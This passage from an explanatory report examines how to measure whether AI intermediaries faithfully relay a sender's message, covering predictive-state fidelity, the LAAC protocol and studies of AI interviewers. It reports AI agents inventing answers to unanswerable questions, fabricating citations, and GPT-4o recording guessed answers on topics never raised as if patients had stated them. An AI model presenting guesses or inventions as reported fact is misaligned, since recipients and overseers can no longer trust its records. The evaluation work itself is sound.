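If a single stage always reverses a yes-or-no answer, the output still determines the original exactly. Equivocation is zero and mutual information is the full 1 bit, the same as for a perfect relay, yet a manager who believes the answer it delivers will be wrong every time. Similarly, a stage that reverses 90% of answers has mutual information of 0.53 bits, the same as one that reverses 10%.

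Shannon treated a consistent, reversible change as distortion, which a receiver can correct by applying the opposite change. An engineer who knows how the equipment behaves can do this, but a manager who reads "You may ship" has no reason to think the original message was "You may not ship". Mutual information measures what an ideal recipient could work out if they knew exactly how the intermediary behaved, whereas fidelity depends on what the actual recipient will understand.

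The ideal recipient also has unlimited time and computing power. An encrypted message can contain everything about a plan and still be useless to someone who can't decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines information relative to a limited set of prediction methods. By that definition, processing can increase the information available to a recipient. A good summary of a 60-email thread can leave a busy manager better informed than the thread would, even though the summary can't contain more information in Shannon's sense.

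### Measuring what the recipient can predict

Wang and Dai (2026), in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, define fidelity by what the recipient needs to predict. An evaluator first chooses a target, F. For a manager deciding whether to ship, F might be whether the batch will pass a retest. X is what the sender provides, and C is the context that the sender and recipient share.

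The next step is to find the predictive state, which is the probability of each outcome given the source and the context:

S_X = P(F | X, C)

Messages that lead to the same probabilities are interchangeable for this purpose. For example, "Three of 40 failed" and "37 of 40 passed" give the same forecast for the retest. Wang and Dai prove that any representation that fully preserves the forecast must contain enough information to recover S_X, although it may contain more. If the evaluator chooses the message itself as the target, every difference between messages matters, and the recipient must be able to reconstruct the message exactly.

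What reaches the recipient, Y, gives a second predictive state, S_Y. To compare the two, the evaluator chooses a loss, which is a penalty for assigning probabilities that fit the outcome badly. The loss should be proper, meaning that forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by reporting anything other than the true probabilities. Wang and Dai define distortion as the rise in expected loss when an ideal forecaster has to work from Y instead of X:

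average of D(S_X ‖ S_Y) = R(Y) − R(X) ≥ 0

Here R(X) is the lowest expected loss anyone could achieve using X and the context C, and R(Y) is the lowest using Y and C. D is the extra expected loss from forecasting with S_Y when S_X is correct, and the average is over messages. The identity holds if the relay has no outside knowledge of the outcome. With a strictly proper loss, where only the true probabilities minimize expected loss, distortion is zero only if the two forecasts always agree.

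Logarithmic loss is −log₂ of the probability given to what actually happens. Someone who forecasts an 82% chance of failure loses 0.29 bits if the batch fails and 2.47 bits if it passes. Under this loss, the distortion becomes a mutual information:

average of D(S_X ‖ S_Y) = I(F; X | Y, C)

This is the information about the outcome that the source would still add for someone who already has the received message and the context.

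So far the recipient is ideal. Wang and Dai then split the whole error of a real AI receiver into three parts:

total excess loss = Δ_comm + Δ_family + Δ_deploy

The communication gap, Δ_comm, is the distortion just defined. The family gap, Δ_family, is the extra loss of the best predictor available to the receiving type of model, given its design, computing limits or interface. The deployment gap, Δ_deploy, is how much worse the deployed model performs than that predictor. Only the communication gap always equals a Shannon quantity under logarithmic loss.

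Under this split, the always-reversing relay has a communication gap of zero, because an ideal recipient would reverse the answer back. The error arises when a recipient takes the words at face value. For an AI reader, the error counts as a deployment gap if a model of that type could have learned to reverse the answer, and as a family gap if it couldn't.

### The split in a shipping decision

In a hypothetical example, an engineer's test reports are good or bad equally often. 90% of batches fail a retest after a bad report, and 10% fail after a good one. The relay reverses the report, from good to bad or bad to good, 10% of the time. The manager reads the result through an assistant that can display a failure risk of 25%, 50% or 75%, but the installed version always displays 50%.

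When the relay delivers "bad", the true chance of failure is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. By the same calculation, it is 18% when the relay delivers "good".

| Forecast based on | Risk stated after "bad" | Expected log loss (bits) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's report, used ideally | 90% | 0.469 | |
| The relayed report, used ideally | 82% | 0.680 | 0.211 (communication) |
| The relayed report, with the best available display | 75% | 0.700 | 0.020 (family) |
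| The relayed report, with the installed assistant | 50% | 1.000 | 0.300 (deployment) |

The total excess loss is 0.531 bits, the same as if the manager had received no report. Repairing the relay alone would not change this total, because the assistant would still display 50%. The communication gap would disappear, but the family gap would rise to 0.105 bits, since 75% is a poor substitute for 90%, and the deployment gap to 0.426. If the assistant is repaired first, the full loss, including the part that no repair can remove, falls to 0.700 bits, and repairing the relay then reduces it to 0.574. A large gap therefore shows where loss occurs under the current set-up, but it doesn't predict how much one repair will reduce it.

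In Wang and Dai's example, three receivers have the same end-to-end score, an excess loss of one bit, but need different remedies. The first never receives the relevant fact and needs a better message. The second receives the fact through an interface that hides it from the predictor, so it needs a better interface. The third could use the fact but doesn't, so it needs better training.

### Tests with language models

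Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested a similar division on synthetic tasks for which they could calculate the ideal forecast. In one example, one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which was delivered. Each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the connectors match, but these reports don't help the recipient work out whether they do. Reporting the connector types would settle the question. An AI that replaces a sender's evidence with a sound judgement can lose everything the recipient needed from it.

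Chu and Shen also predicted how much information agents would lose by passing on probabilities instead of evidence. Across nine settings of a task with noisy sensors, the predicted loss was within 0.020 nats (about 0.03 bits) of the penalty they observed with Qwen3.5-27B. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B deviated more because it made mistakes in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence. Theory can therefore predict a message format's information loss well when the models make few errors.

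Reducing evidence to a decision can be worse than reducing it to a probability. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) analyses agents that pool evidence over several rounds. They reach the best possible forecast if they exchange probabilities, but can get stuck on their first choice if they exchange only actions. In one three-round case, exchanging only actions leads to a decision that differs from the best one a quarter of the time. An assistant that reports only "ship" or "don't ship" similarly hides how close the decision was.

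Some errors occurred after complete messages had arrived. Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B a full lookup table of 1,024 entries in compact code, and it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. When they raised its reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), it answered all 25 correctly. The message hadn't changed, so the three errors came from how the model used it.

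They also tested whether knowing the recipient's question before choosing what to send helps. With messages limited to 64 tokens and one indexed line for each fact, both Qwen models answered all 100 lookup questions when the question came first, compared with 74 when the sender chose without it. For tables of up to 64 entries, the advantage disappeared once a compact code let the sender fit the whole table in the message. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, didn't benefit from asking first because it left the question out of 32 of 50 exchanges. An AI that answers questions from a complete record thus has an advantage over one that writes a short summary in advance, provided it passes the question on properly.

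### Ordinary messages

In these experiments, the researchers set the probabilities, but nobody knows the probability of every email an engineer might have written, or of every summary an AI might have produced from it. When there are only a few possible messages, such as five stances towards a proposal, an experimenter can send each one many times and count what arrives, but for free text they have to estimate the probabilities.

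He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, estimated the mutual information between documents and AI summaries. Their method takes a summary z of document x and asks how much more probable z is given x than given a typical document in the set:

Î = average of log₂ [ p(z | x) / mean of p(z | x′) over all N documents ]

Here x′ runs through the whole set, including x. A language model supplies the probabilities. The estimate can't exceed log₂ N, so with 20 documents the maximum is 4.3 bits, however much the documents contain. A summary reaches the maximum once it clearly matches its own document and no other in the set, and further detail doesn't raise the score.

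Even so, the estimate was informative. Summaries by a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters carried 5.5 times as many bits per token as those by the 1.5-billion-parameter version and led to 1.6 times the accuracy. But 36.3% of the summarising errors that He and colleagues classified were summaries containing a wrong answer. A medical summary with the right patient and the wrong dose may still be easy to match to its source, so it could get a high score. The method is better suited to comparing summarisers than to checking a particular message. The experiments also mainly used older models from the Qwen-2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families, which don't reason at length before answering.

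Choosing the target is harder than estimating probabilities, because people may disagree about what a message is for. If F is the retest result, an AI can drop "please hold the shipment" without penalty, since the request doesn't change the forecast. Making F the engineer's answer to "May I ship on Wednesday?" would protect the request, but the AI could then drop the engineer's reasons. The choice of loss matters too. If shipping a bad batch costs 20 times as much as holding a good one, the manager should hold any batch with more than a 4.8% risk of failure. In the shipping example, even a good report leaves a 10% risk, so the manager holds every batch and the relay's mistakes don't change that decision.

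Recipients also start with different knowledge. Leaving out "of 40" does no harm to a colleague who knows the batch size, because the number is already part of the shared context C. Relay A is at least as good as relay B for every possible decision only if someone could reproduce B's output by garbling A's. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains this condition, called the Blackwell order, and why the amount of information alone can't replace it. If one relay keeps the failure figures and another keeps the hold request, neither output can be garbled into the other, so any ranking of the two relays favours some recipients over others.

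Evaluators who can't assign probabilities could compare the conclusions that follow from each version of the message. *Semantic Channel Theory* (2026) proposes measures of this kind, including one based on the overlap between the two sets of conclusions. Dropping "7.5% failed" loses no information if the message still includes "three of 40", because the percentage follows from the count. But someone has to supply the rules of inference, and explicit rules rarely capture what everyday hints such as "I wouldn't sign for that batch" imply.

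The three-way split is easier to apply here than the exact numbers. An evaluator can write questions that matter to a particular recipient and have the sender answer them. Two readers then answer the same questions, one with the sender's full reference and the other with only the AI's output. If a stronger reader does much better with the same output, the output contained the information and the weaker reader failed to use it. If even strong readers need the reference, the AI has probably lost information or made it too hard to find.

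## The LAAC protocol for scoring an AI intermediary

Rafi and colleagues presented LAAC, a system that interviews a sender and answers recipients' questions, at the IEEE workshop DISTILL in November 2025. They also proposed a way to test such systems at the capture, representation and retrieval stages, and tried parts of it on a working version of LAAC. The trial was small, and they call its findings preliminary. The test's design deserves more attention than its scores, because anyone evaluating such a system has to decide who plays the sender, what counts as a right answer and which questions to ask.

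### Three agents and six steps

LAAC divides the work among three agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The Interview Agent questions the sender. It might ask about objectives, stakeholders, action items and deadlines for a business message, or about motivation, related work, methods, results and limitations for an academic paper. It should ask again when an answer is ambiguous, and acknowledge gaps instead of filling them. The Extraction Agent turns the whole transcript into a structured record of the sender's claims, how they are linked, the evidence for them and how certain they are. The Query Agent answers the recipient's questions using only that record, and should say when the record doesn't contain the answer.

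A message goes through six steps:

1. The sender opens a session with the Interview Agent.
2. The Interview Agent asks its questions.
3. The Extraction Agent turns the transcript into a record.
4. The sender reviews the record and can correct it.
5. The recipient puts questions to the Query Agent.
6. The Query Agent finds the relevant content and answers.

Because the Query Agent never reads the transcript, the recipient can't learn anything the Extraction Agent left out unless the sender restored it at step 4. Until the sender checks the record, it is only a model's interpretation of an interview, although Rafi and colleagues call it the "canonical source of truth" and equate it with what the sender meant.

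Rafi and colleagues built a web version of LAAC for academic papers. An author describes the research in conversation, and peer reviewers question the Query Agent instead of reading a manuscript. All three agents ran on Anthropic's Claude, but they don't say which version. One of their sample questions for reviewers is whether the claims have adequate support. A faithful intermediary can answer that only by setting out the author's evidence, because a judgment of the evidence would come from the AI rather than the author.

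The working version also did not handle certainty as designed. Its records did not adequately separate stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims, and the Query Agent presented all of them with equal confidence.

### Thirteen metrics

The protocol has three tests. Capture fidelity compares the record with what the sender had to say, reproducibility compares several records made from the same interview, and query response integrity checks the answers given to recipients. Rafi and colleagues defined 13 metrics for these tests and published figures for four.

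| Test | Metric | What it measures | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture fidelity | Content coverage | Share of the original document's key concepts that appear in the record | None |
| | Semantic accuracy | Correctness of the record's claims and relationships, as judged by people | Two ranges |
| | Information addition | Share of the record's concepts found in neither the interview nor the original | None |
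| | Information omission | Share of the interview's key concepts missing from the record | None |
| Reproducibility | Structural similarity | Overlap in how the records are organised | None |
| | Semantic equivalence | Agreement on core claims and relationships | None |
| | Detail consistency | Stability of facts, numbers and citations | One example |
| | Variability analysis | How much the records differ, and why | None |
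| Query response integrity | Answer accuracy | Correctness of answers to answerable questions | One rate |
| | Hallucination rate | How often answers contain invented information | One rate |
| | Citation accuracy | Correctness of attributions and references | None |
| | Uncertainty calibration | Whether the answers express suitable confidence and admit gaps | None |
| | Source conflation | How often answers wrongly combine separate sources | None |

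Coverage is the share of a paper's key concepts that reach the record, while omission is the share of concepts raised in the interview that the record leaves out. Together they show where information was lost. Suppose a paper has 20 key concepts, the interview brings out 16 of them and the record keeps 14. Coverage is 14/20, or 70%, and omission is 2/16, or 12.5%. The interview missed four concepts and the extraction lost two, so improving the interview would help more than improving the extraction. Publishing both numbers for the trial would have shown which agent to fix.

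The addition metric has a loophole because it counts a concept as an addition only if the concept is missing from both the interview and the original. If the author never mentions a result in the interview and the Extraction Agent fills in the correct figure anyway, the figure isn't counted as an addition, and coverage goes up.

### Capturing a paper through an interview

An evaluator tests capture by choosing an existing document and asking an expert in the field to play its author. The expert uses the document to answer the Interview Agent's questions, the Extraction Agent makes a record, and the evaluator compares the record with the document. Rafi and colleagues used five published computer science papers. Human evaluators put semantic accuracy at about 85–90% for abstracts and high-level contributions and 60–70% for detailed methods and statistical results.

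The errors are consistent with that gap. The records sometimes omitted or approximated numerical results, so an author's "94.3% accuracy" might become "high accuracy". They also described methods too generally, which risked losing details another researcher would need to repeat the work. Some records confused research that an author was building on with research that the author was contrasting with their own. A check for key concepts alone would miss that error, because the topic stays the same while the relationship is reversed. Rafi and colleagues suggest that models lean towards abstraction because so much of their training involves summarising, but they didn't test that explanation.

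It is plausible that an AI intermediary would lose details more often than main points, and the difference is large. But the percentages are hard to interpret because Rafi and colleagues don't report how many evaluators there were, how many claims they checked or how often they agreed. The test also used only five papers, so one that scored 50 points below the rest would lower the average by ten.

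The role-play also differs from carrying a real message because the expert works from a document rather than an intention of their own. Somebody has already chosen the content, settled on the wording and resolved the contradictions, so the test measures how well an AI can recover a finished text through conversation. Like other tests with an assigned message, it reveals little about senders who are still making up their minds. This could bias the results in either direction. An expert with the paper at hand can read out exact figures that a real author might misremember, but a real author knows which result matters most and would probably insist on including it.

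Academic papers are easy to test with because they have a standard structure and facts that evaluators can verify. But they consist mostly of assertions, so a test built on them gives little evidence about whether an AI intermediary would relay "please hold the shipment" as a request, or relay a hint at all.

A low capture score can have several causes. If the record lacks the 94.3%, the expert may have forgotten to mention it, the Interview Agent may never have asked about results, or the Extraction Agent may have dropped it. Comparing the record with the original document can't distinguish these causes. Rafi and colleagues logged the transcripts, so an evaluator could compare the document with the transcript and then the transcript with the record. Reading the questions would help separate the expert's lapses from the interviewer's. If the agent asked "What accuracy did you reach?" and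 the expert answered "It was high", the agent could have pressed for a number, but it did raise the subject.

Using published papers is also a problem because Claude may have seen them in training. A model that remembers a paper can fill in details that the interview missed, and the loophole in the addition metric would hide this. The model could not do the same for a private email.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) avoids this difficulty by filling a database with made-up entities and relationships, then using templates instead of a language model to turn them into documents. Every question has a known answer, and an evaluator can generate new documents whenever a model may have seen the old ones. An evaluator of LAAC could give role-players invented facts in the same way, although the sender would still have a script.

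*InterviewPlayground* (2026) replaces the human role-player with a simulated one that has preset memories. Before each reply, the system retrieves the five memories most relevant to the interviewer's question, and the simulated participant gives background only when directly asked. An interviewer that asks poor questions therefore gets less information, a weakness that may not show when a helpful expert answers from a paper.

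### One transcript, ten records

In the reproducibility test, an evaluator runs the same interview transcript through the Extraction Agent repeatedly and compares the records. Rafi and colleagues did this ten times at different temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token.

The ten records had the same major sections, but their subsections varied considerably, and specific claims were missing from some records or worded differently. One limitation the author had mentioned in the interview appeared in seven records. Some records also contained connections the author had never stated. Lower temperatures (0.1 to 0.3) gave more consistent structures but sometimes missed nuances. Higher temperatures (0.7 to 1.0) captured more detail but produced more variation than Rafi and colleagues considered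 acceptable.

Recipients see only one record, so this variation makes what they learn depend partly on luck. If a message contained five units that each had an independent 70% chance of surviving, a single extraction would keep all five only 17% of the time. This probably exaggerates the problem for a typical message, because Rafi and colleagues chose the limitation as an example of inconsistency and don't say how many other claims survived every time.

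Seven out of ten is also a rough estimate. The 95% interval, calculated with a method described below, runs from 40% to 89%, and even that assumes ten runs under the same conditions. Here the temperature changed between runs, so we can't tell how much of the variation came from temperature and how much from chance. Repeating the extraction ten times at each of several temperatures would separate the two.

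Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical records either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The same transcript and settings can therefore produce a different record when the server is busier.

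This test doesn't work in its original form on some newer models. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the temperature setting and ignores any value it receives. An evaluator who reuses an old script might think they are comparing temperatures when every run uses the same configuration. Evaluators can still repeat the test without varying the temperature, which is closer to what users experience, since most of them never see the setting.

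Perfectly consistent records can still be wrong. An Extraction Agent that always drops the limitation is worse for the recipient than one that keeps it seven times in ten, even though its output is more reproducible. Choosing a temperature for consistency alone can favour the agent that always drops it. Roig found a similar tension in answering questions about documents. Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, a temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of cases, but a higher temperature produced fewer invented answers in 53% of cases.

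### Fifty questions for the Query Agent

To test retrieval, an evaluator makes a record from a known document and writes three kinds of question: those with answers stated in the record, those that require an inference from it, and those that can't be answered from it. Rafi and colleagues asked 50 questions in all. The Query Agent answered 82% of the directly answerable ones accurately. When a question was unanswerable, it invented a plausible reply 31% of the time instead of indicating that it couldn't answer.

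It also sometimes made up page numbers, publication years or author names for citations that lacked them, and occasionally credited one paper's findings to another. It rarely expressed uncertainty when it went beyond the record. Rafi and colleagues give no rates for these errors and no score for the questions that required inference. Those questions are the hardest to mark, because an evaluator has to decide beforehand which inferences are legitimate.

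They also don't say how many of the 50 questions were in each group. A split of 17, 17 and 16 would fit both published rates, since 14 out of 17 is 82% and 5 out of 16 is 31%, but so would other splits.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the usual formula for error bars tends to understate the uncertainty in tests this small. For 14 correct answers out of 17 it gives a range of 64% to 100.5%, which includes an impossible score. They recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

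[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 14 out of 17, the formula gives 59% to 94%. The next table applies the formula to three possible numbers of unanswerable questions, each of which gives a rate of 31%.

| Unanswerable questions | Invented answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4 | 13% to 58% |
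| 16 | 5 | 14% to 56% |
| 26 | 8 | 17% to 50% |

On any of these splits, the true rate could be as low as about one in six or as high as one in two. That is enough to conclude that this version of LAAC invented answers too often for a trusted intermediary, but not enough to rank LAAC against another system unless the difference is very large. The intervals treat every question as independent, but questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. If the 50 questions concerned only a few papers, the real uncertainty is greater.

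In this test, a question is unanswerable if the record doesn't contain the answer, even if the sender gave it in the interview. Suppose the engineer said that the hold lapses if the client objects, but the Extraction Agent left this out of the record. If a manager then asks about the client, the Query Agent gets full marks for saying that the record doesn't cover the point, even though the manager doesn't learn what the engineer wanted them to know.

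A rough calculation shows how the stages might combine. Take 100 questions about a paper's methods and statistics, and assume that the record correctly holds the answers to 65 of them, the middle of the range for detailed content. At 82% accuracy, the recipient gets about 53 right answers and 12 inaccurate or incomplete ones. The record can't answer the other 35 questions. At the 31% rate, the agent invents replies to about 11 of these and reports having no answer to 24. Only about half the questions get a right answer, a lower success rate than at any single stage. Rafi and colleagues report that errors built up as information passed between agents, but they published no end-to-end score. This calculation is only an illustration, because it treats their accuracy range as the share of details that survive and assumes that the stages fail independently.

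Roig measured invented answers on a much larger scale, though with different systems: 35 open-weight models, none of them a version of Claude. The study separated questions about things that appear nowhere in the documents from questions about a detail missing from one particular document. With 32,000 tokens of documents and each model's best settings, GLM 4.5 did best, inventing answers to 1.19% of these questions. The median model invented answers to about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 models tested stayed below 10%. LAAC's 31% is close to Roig's median, but that may be a coincidence, since the documents and questions were different.

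Roig's results also support scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately, as LAAC does. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document but invented answers to 53% of the unanswerable ones. A single average would hide this difference and shift with the mix of questions. Reporting only the invention rate would also be misleading, because an agent that refused every question would get a perfect score of zero.

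In all these tests, the evaluator writes the questions, so the scores don't show what a real recipient would fail to ask. An evaluator could instead give recipients a task, such as deciding whether to ship, and check which of the sender's critical points came up.

### Does the sender's review help?

The sender's review at step 4 could repair many of these errors, but Rafi and colleagues don't report testing it. They don't give scores for a record before and after review, or say how often senders changed anything. They recommend that senders confirm the record before recipients see it, which was already part of the design.

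Doctors review AI-written drafts in a similar way, and the evidence from medicine is mixed. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes from speech, cites research in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice what is missing. In one set of simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which is reasonable for a medical record but long for a short email.

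Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a less encouraging simulation, in which twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. LAAC's users might do better, because a sender who has just finished an interview knows the message better than a busy doctor knows a patient's query. But they might also remember mentioning the exception and assume that the record contains it.

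An evaluator could test sender review by planting known errors in the records. Some senders would get a record with a condition missing, while others would get one with an added claim or a suspicion stated as fact. The evaluator would count how many errors of each kind the senders correct to see which kinds review reliably catches. The evaluator would also need to count the good entries that senders make worse and measure how long they spend on the review.

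### Remedies and a larger test

Rafi and colleagues acknowledge most of the gaps. They tested one implementation on a small sample from mainly one field, with inputs they controlled, and they haven't checked whether their metrics predict how much users trust the system or how well it works in practice. They plan to compare GPT-4, Claude and Llama on messages that range from simple emails to research papers, but their reported results come from Claude and computer science papers. They also want people to validate every automated score.

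One remedy they propose is to link each entry in the record to the interview statement behind it. This would expose claims the sender never made, but not omissions, because a missing entry has no link to check. It would help if the software also highlighted every interview statement that no entry used. The engineer would then see that "unless the client objects" had been left out and could ask to have it restored.

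The LAAC paper also suggests having several models extract the record independently and then reconciling the results. How well this works depends on the rule for reconciling them. Suppose a limitation has a 70% chance of appearing in each record and an invented connection has a 10% chance. With three independent records, keeping everything that appears at least once preserves the limitation 97% of the time, but also keeps the invented connection 27% of the time. A majority vote reduces the chance of keeping the invented connection to 3%, but preserves the limitation only 78% of the time, little better than with one record. If the models tend to make the same errors, such as dropping caveats, the gain will be smaller. A sensible compromise is to accept what the records agree on and ask the sender about the rest, which also shortens the review.

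Rafi and colleagues want the Query Agent to have a way to detect when the record can't support an answer, and confidence levels that carry through from the interview to the reply. A new trial could easily include both, since the existing metrics cover them.

No replication or larger follow-up appears to have been published by December 2026. A new study should name the exact model version, because the 2025 scores can't be assigned to any particular Claude model or applied to those released since. It would also need many more questions. Measuring an invention rate near 31% to within five percentage points takes about 330 unanswerable questions, and more if they cluster around a few documents.

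## How well an AI captures what the sender wants to say

An AI that interviews a sender has to choose its questions, follow up on the answers, notice ambiguity, record what the sender says and mark what it never asked about. The finished record alone doesn't show which of these tasks the AI got wrong, so an evaluator needs a reference suited to each. The examples below come from the engineer's message about the shipment.

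| Task | Typical error | Example | Reference that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Omission | The AI never asks what could end the hold | A list the engineer wrote before the interview |
| Following up | Omission of detail | The engineer mentions "a few failures" and the AI moves on | Facts the engineer is known to hold but gives only when pressed |
| Recognising ambiguity | Alteration | The AI takes "until Thursday" to include Thursday | The engineer's own choice between the two readings |
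| Recording answers | Omission, addition or alteration | A suspected seal becomes a faulty seal | A recording or transcript of the interview |
| Marking what was never asked | Addition | The record says the client hasn't objected, though nobody mentioned the client | The transcript, checked topic by topic |

Evaluators can check the last two tasks from the transcript alone, but a transcript does not show which questions the AI failed to ask. To find those, they also need a reference from outside the interview, which is why the LAAC trial had experts play authors whose papers already existed.

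Some systems check these tasks separately. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform in which a language model decides at set points whether the respondent has already answered a question, refused to answer, or had enough follow-ups. An interviewer without such checks can become tiresome. *InterviewPlayground* reports a study of AI interviews with real people in which repetitive questioning was the most common failure in the worst-rated interviews. One participant complained of getting the same question six times.

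In a pilot with 40 students, Gårdhus and colleagues found no significant difference between AInterviewer and trained human interviewers in how relevant or specific the answers were. The pilot used an older model with 7 billion parameters and was too small to show that the two are equally good. Neither rating measures whether the answers matched what the students wanted to say, so a relevant and specific answer could still omit a student's main point.

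### Answers to questions nobody asked

In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, as interviewers of two simulated psychiatric patients. Another language model played each patient from a written case with ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient had children or drank alcohol. Six clinicians each interviewed one patient for about 20 minutes, although real intakes at Johns Hopkins, where the team works, routinely take more than an hour. GPT-4o interviewed each patient five times, sending as many messages as the clinicians did on average. GPT-4o then filled in a form about the patient from the transcript of every interview, including the clinicians', and could mark a topic as unclear or not addressed.

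| Measure | Clinicians (6 sessions) | GPT-4o (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: correct share of the answers given | 30/30 (100%) | 74/78 (95%) |
| Accuracy: correct share of all ten facts | 30/60 (50%) | 74/100 (74%) |
| Facts with a "yes" answer recovered | 7/18 (39%) | 22/25 (88%) |
| Answers on topics never raised | 5 (0.8 per session) | 21 (2.1 per run) |
| Safety concern identified | 3/6 (50%) | 9/10 (90%) |
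| Identified concern explored in detail | 2/3 (67%) | 3/9 (33%) |

GPT-4o's interviews produced a fuller record, but it contained 2.5 times as many answers per session on topics that nobody had raised. Every such answer was "no", and nearly all were right because they concerned things that most patients don't have. The recipient can't tell these guesses from real answers, since "No tobacco use" reads the same whether the patient denied smoking or the interviewer never asked.

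The guesses also raise the accuracy scores. If all the guesses concerned the ten scored facts, removing them would reduce accuracy to about 54% for GPT-4o and 42% for the clinicians, halving the gap between them. An evaluator measuring fidelity should count each guess as an addition, even when it is correct. GPT-4o filled in both sets of forms, so the guesses arose when it turned the transcripts into records. The interviews determined only how many gaps it had to fill. Clinicians also completed their own forms, which matched GPT-4o's on 87% of the facts.

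The ten facts are a poor measure of follow-up. Each case also included a safety concern, such as a risk of self-harm, that should have led to further questions. In six of its ten runs, GPT-4o changed the subject after a disclosure without acknowledging it. A clinician who got a similar deflection from the same patient pursued it for six turns in a row. The percentages can't establish how common this difference is, because the 95% Wilson intervals run from 21% to 94% for the clinicians and from 12% to 65% for GPT-4o. Newer models may follow up better.

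### What simulated senders make measurable

A simulated sender has a written profile, so an evaluator knows everything an interviewer could have learned. In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) used survey responses to build 200 simulated workers with different views and experiences of AI. Several AI interviewers questioned them, using a guide with 48 subtopics. For each subtopic, a model judge compared the transcript with the facts in the profile and scored how well the interview had covered them.

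The judge scored the transcript, not the notes that SparkMe takes during the interview. This separates the quality of the questions from the quality of the record, but it also means that SparkMe could get a perfect score and still take bad notes. The judge's scores agreed only moderately with those of human experts, with a Kendall's tau of 0.52. Tau is 1 when two sets of scores put everything in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

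A guide can't anticipate everything a sender might want to say, so SparkMe's developers also reward an interviewer for exploring relevant subjects that the guide leaves out. They define the utility of an interview as

U = αC − βL + γE

Here C is coverage of the guide, L is the number of questions after the first ten, and E is coverage of subjects that the sender introduced. With their weights (α = 1/48, β = 1/72, γ = 1/24), fully covering a new subject is worth twice as much as fully covering a planned one, and as much as asking three fewer questions. During the interview, SparkMe simulates the sender's likely replies to several lines of questioning and favours the line with the highest expected utility. This could uncover a point such as an engineer's exception about the client, provided the engineer first says something that hints at it.

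When all the interviewers ran on Qwen3-30B, SparkMe had the highest average coverage, at 0.977 out of 1, followed by Interview-GPT at 0.930. With GPT-4.1-mini, Interview-GPT reached 0.995 and SparkMe stayed at 0.977. *InterviewPlayground* later tested the same two systems and three others on GPT-5.4 mini, with different topics and a 30-minute limit. In that test, LLMRoleplay, a simpler interviewer that works through the guide in order, had the highest coverage with both real and simulated participants. These results therefore don't support ranking the interviewers independently of the models and guides they use.

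InterviewPlayground gives its participants imperfections that affect the interview. Each one has a low, medium or high level of six traits: knowledge, understanding, self-reflection, memory, talkativeness and willingness to disclose. Each also has 200 memories, only six of them written to be relevant to the research questions. Random noise in the search for relevant memories imitates forgetting. Participants with low talkativeness give short answers, so the interviewer has to follow up.

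To check whether simulation predicts performance with people, the developers ran 15 studies with 450 participants, covering five AI interviewers and three topics. They compared each interviewer's average results on each topic with its results in simulation. The correlation averaged 0.86 across 12 measures, including counts of leading and unclear questions, which a model judge identifies from the transcript. Even a simulator with 4 billion parameters gave an average correlation of 0.83, so designers can run early tests cheaply.

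This is good evidence for using simulation to compare interviewers, but it doesn't show that a simulation can predict whether an AI will capture a given person's message. Nobody knew everything the 450 people could have said, so the developers measured how much of the guide was covered rather than how much of each person's message was.

Simulations were worst at predicting how people felt, with correlations of 0.60 for comfort and 0.67 for overall experience. Real participants who disliked a question often said nothing and complained in the survey afterwards, but simulated ones tended to object openly, which prompted the interviewer to move on. An AI could therefore look considerate in simulation and still press a real sender who is quietly holding something back. The designers also left out hostile and impaired participants.

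Even a known profile can be a faulty reference. One of the simulated patients in the study by Shi and colleagues mentioned drinking wine occasionally, although its case described a patient who drank no alcohol. An interviewer who recorded the wine faithfully would have lost a point.

Real senders can judge how well an AI's summary captures what they said. Anugraha and colleagues had 70 workers interviewed, half by SparkMe and half by a system called MimiTalk, and then asked them to rate a summary of the discussion. SparkMe scored higher for coverage (4.37 out of 5 against 3.14) and correctness (4.23 against 3.46). Five researchers with experience of qualitative or human-centred work rated 20 of the transcripts and preferred SparkMe's follow-up questions, but some noted that its long, heavily framed questions could restrict what participants said. An automated audit of both systems put only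 five questions in its worst category for leading the participant, but milder framing may escape such an audit and still influence a sender's answers.

### Accurate transcripts that lack the answer

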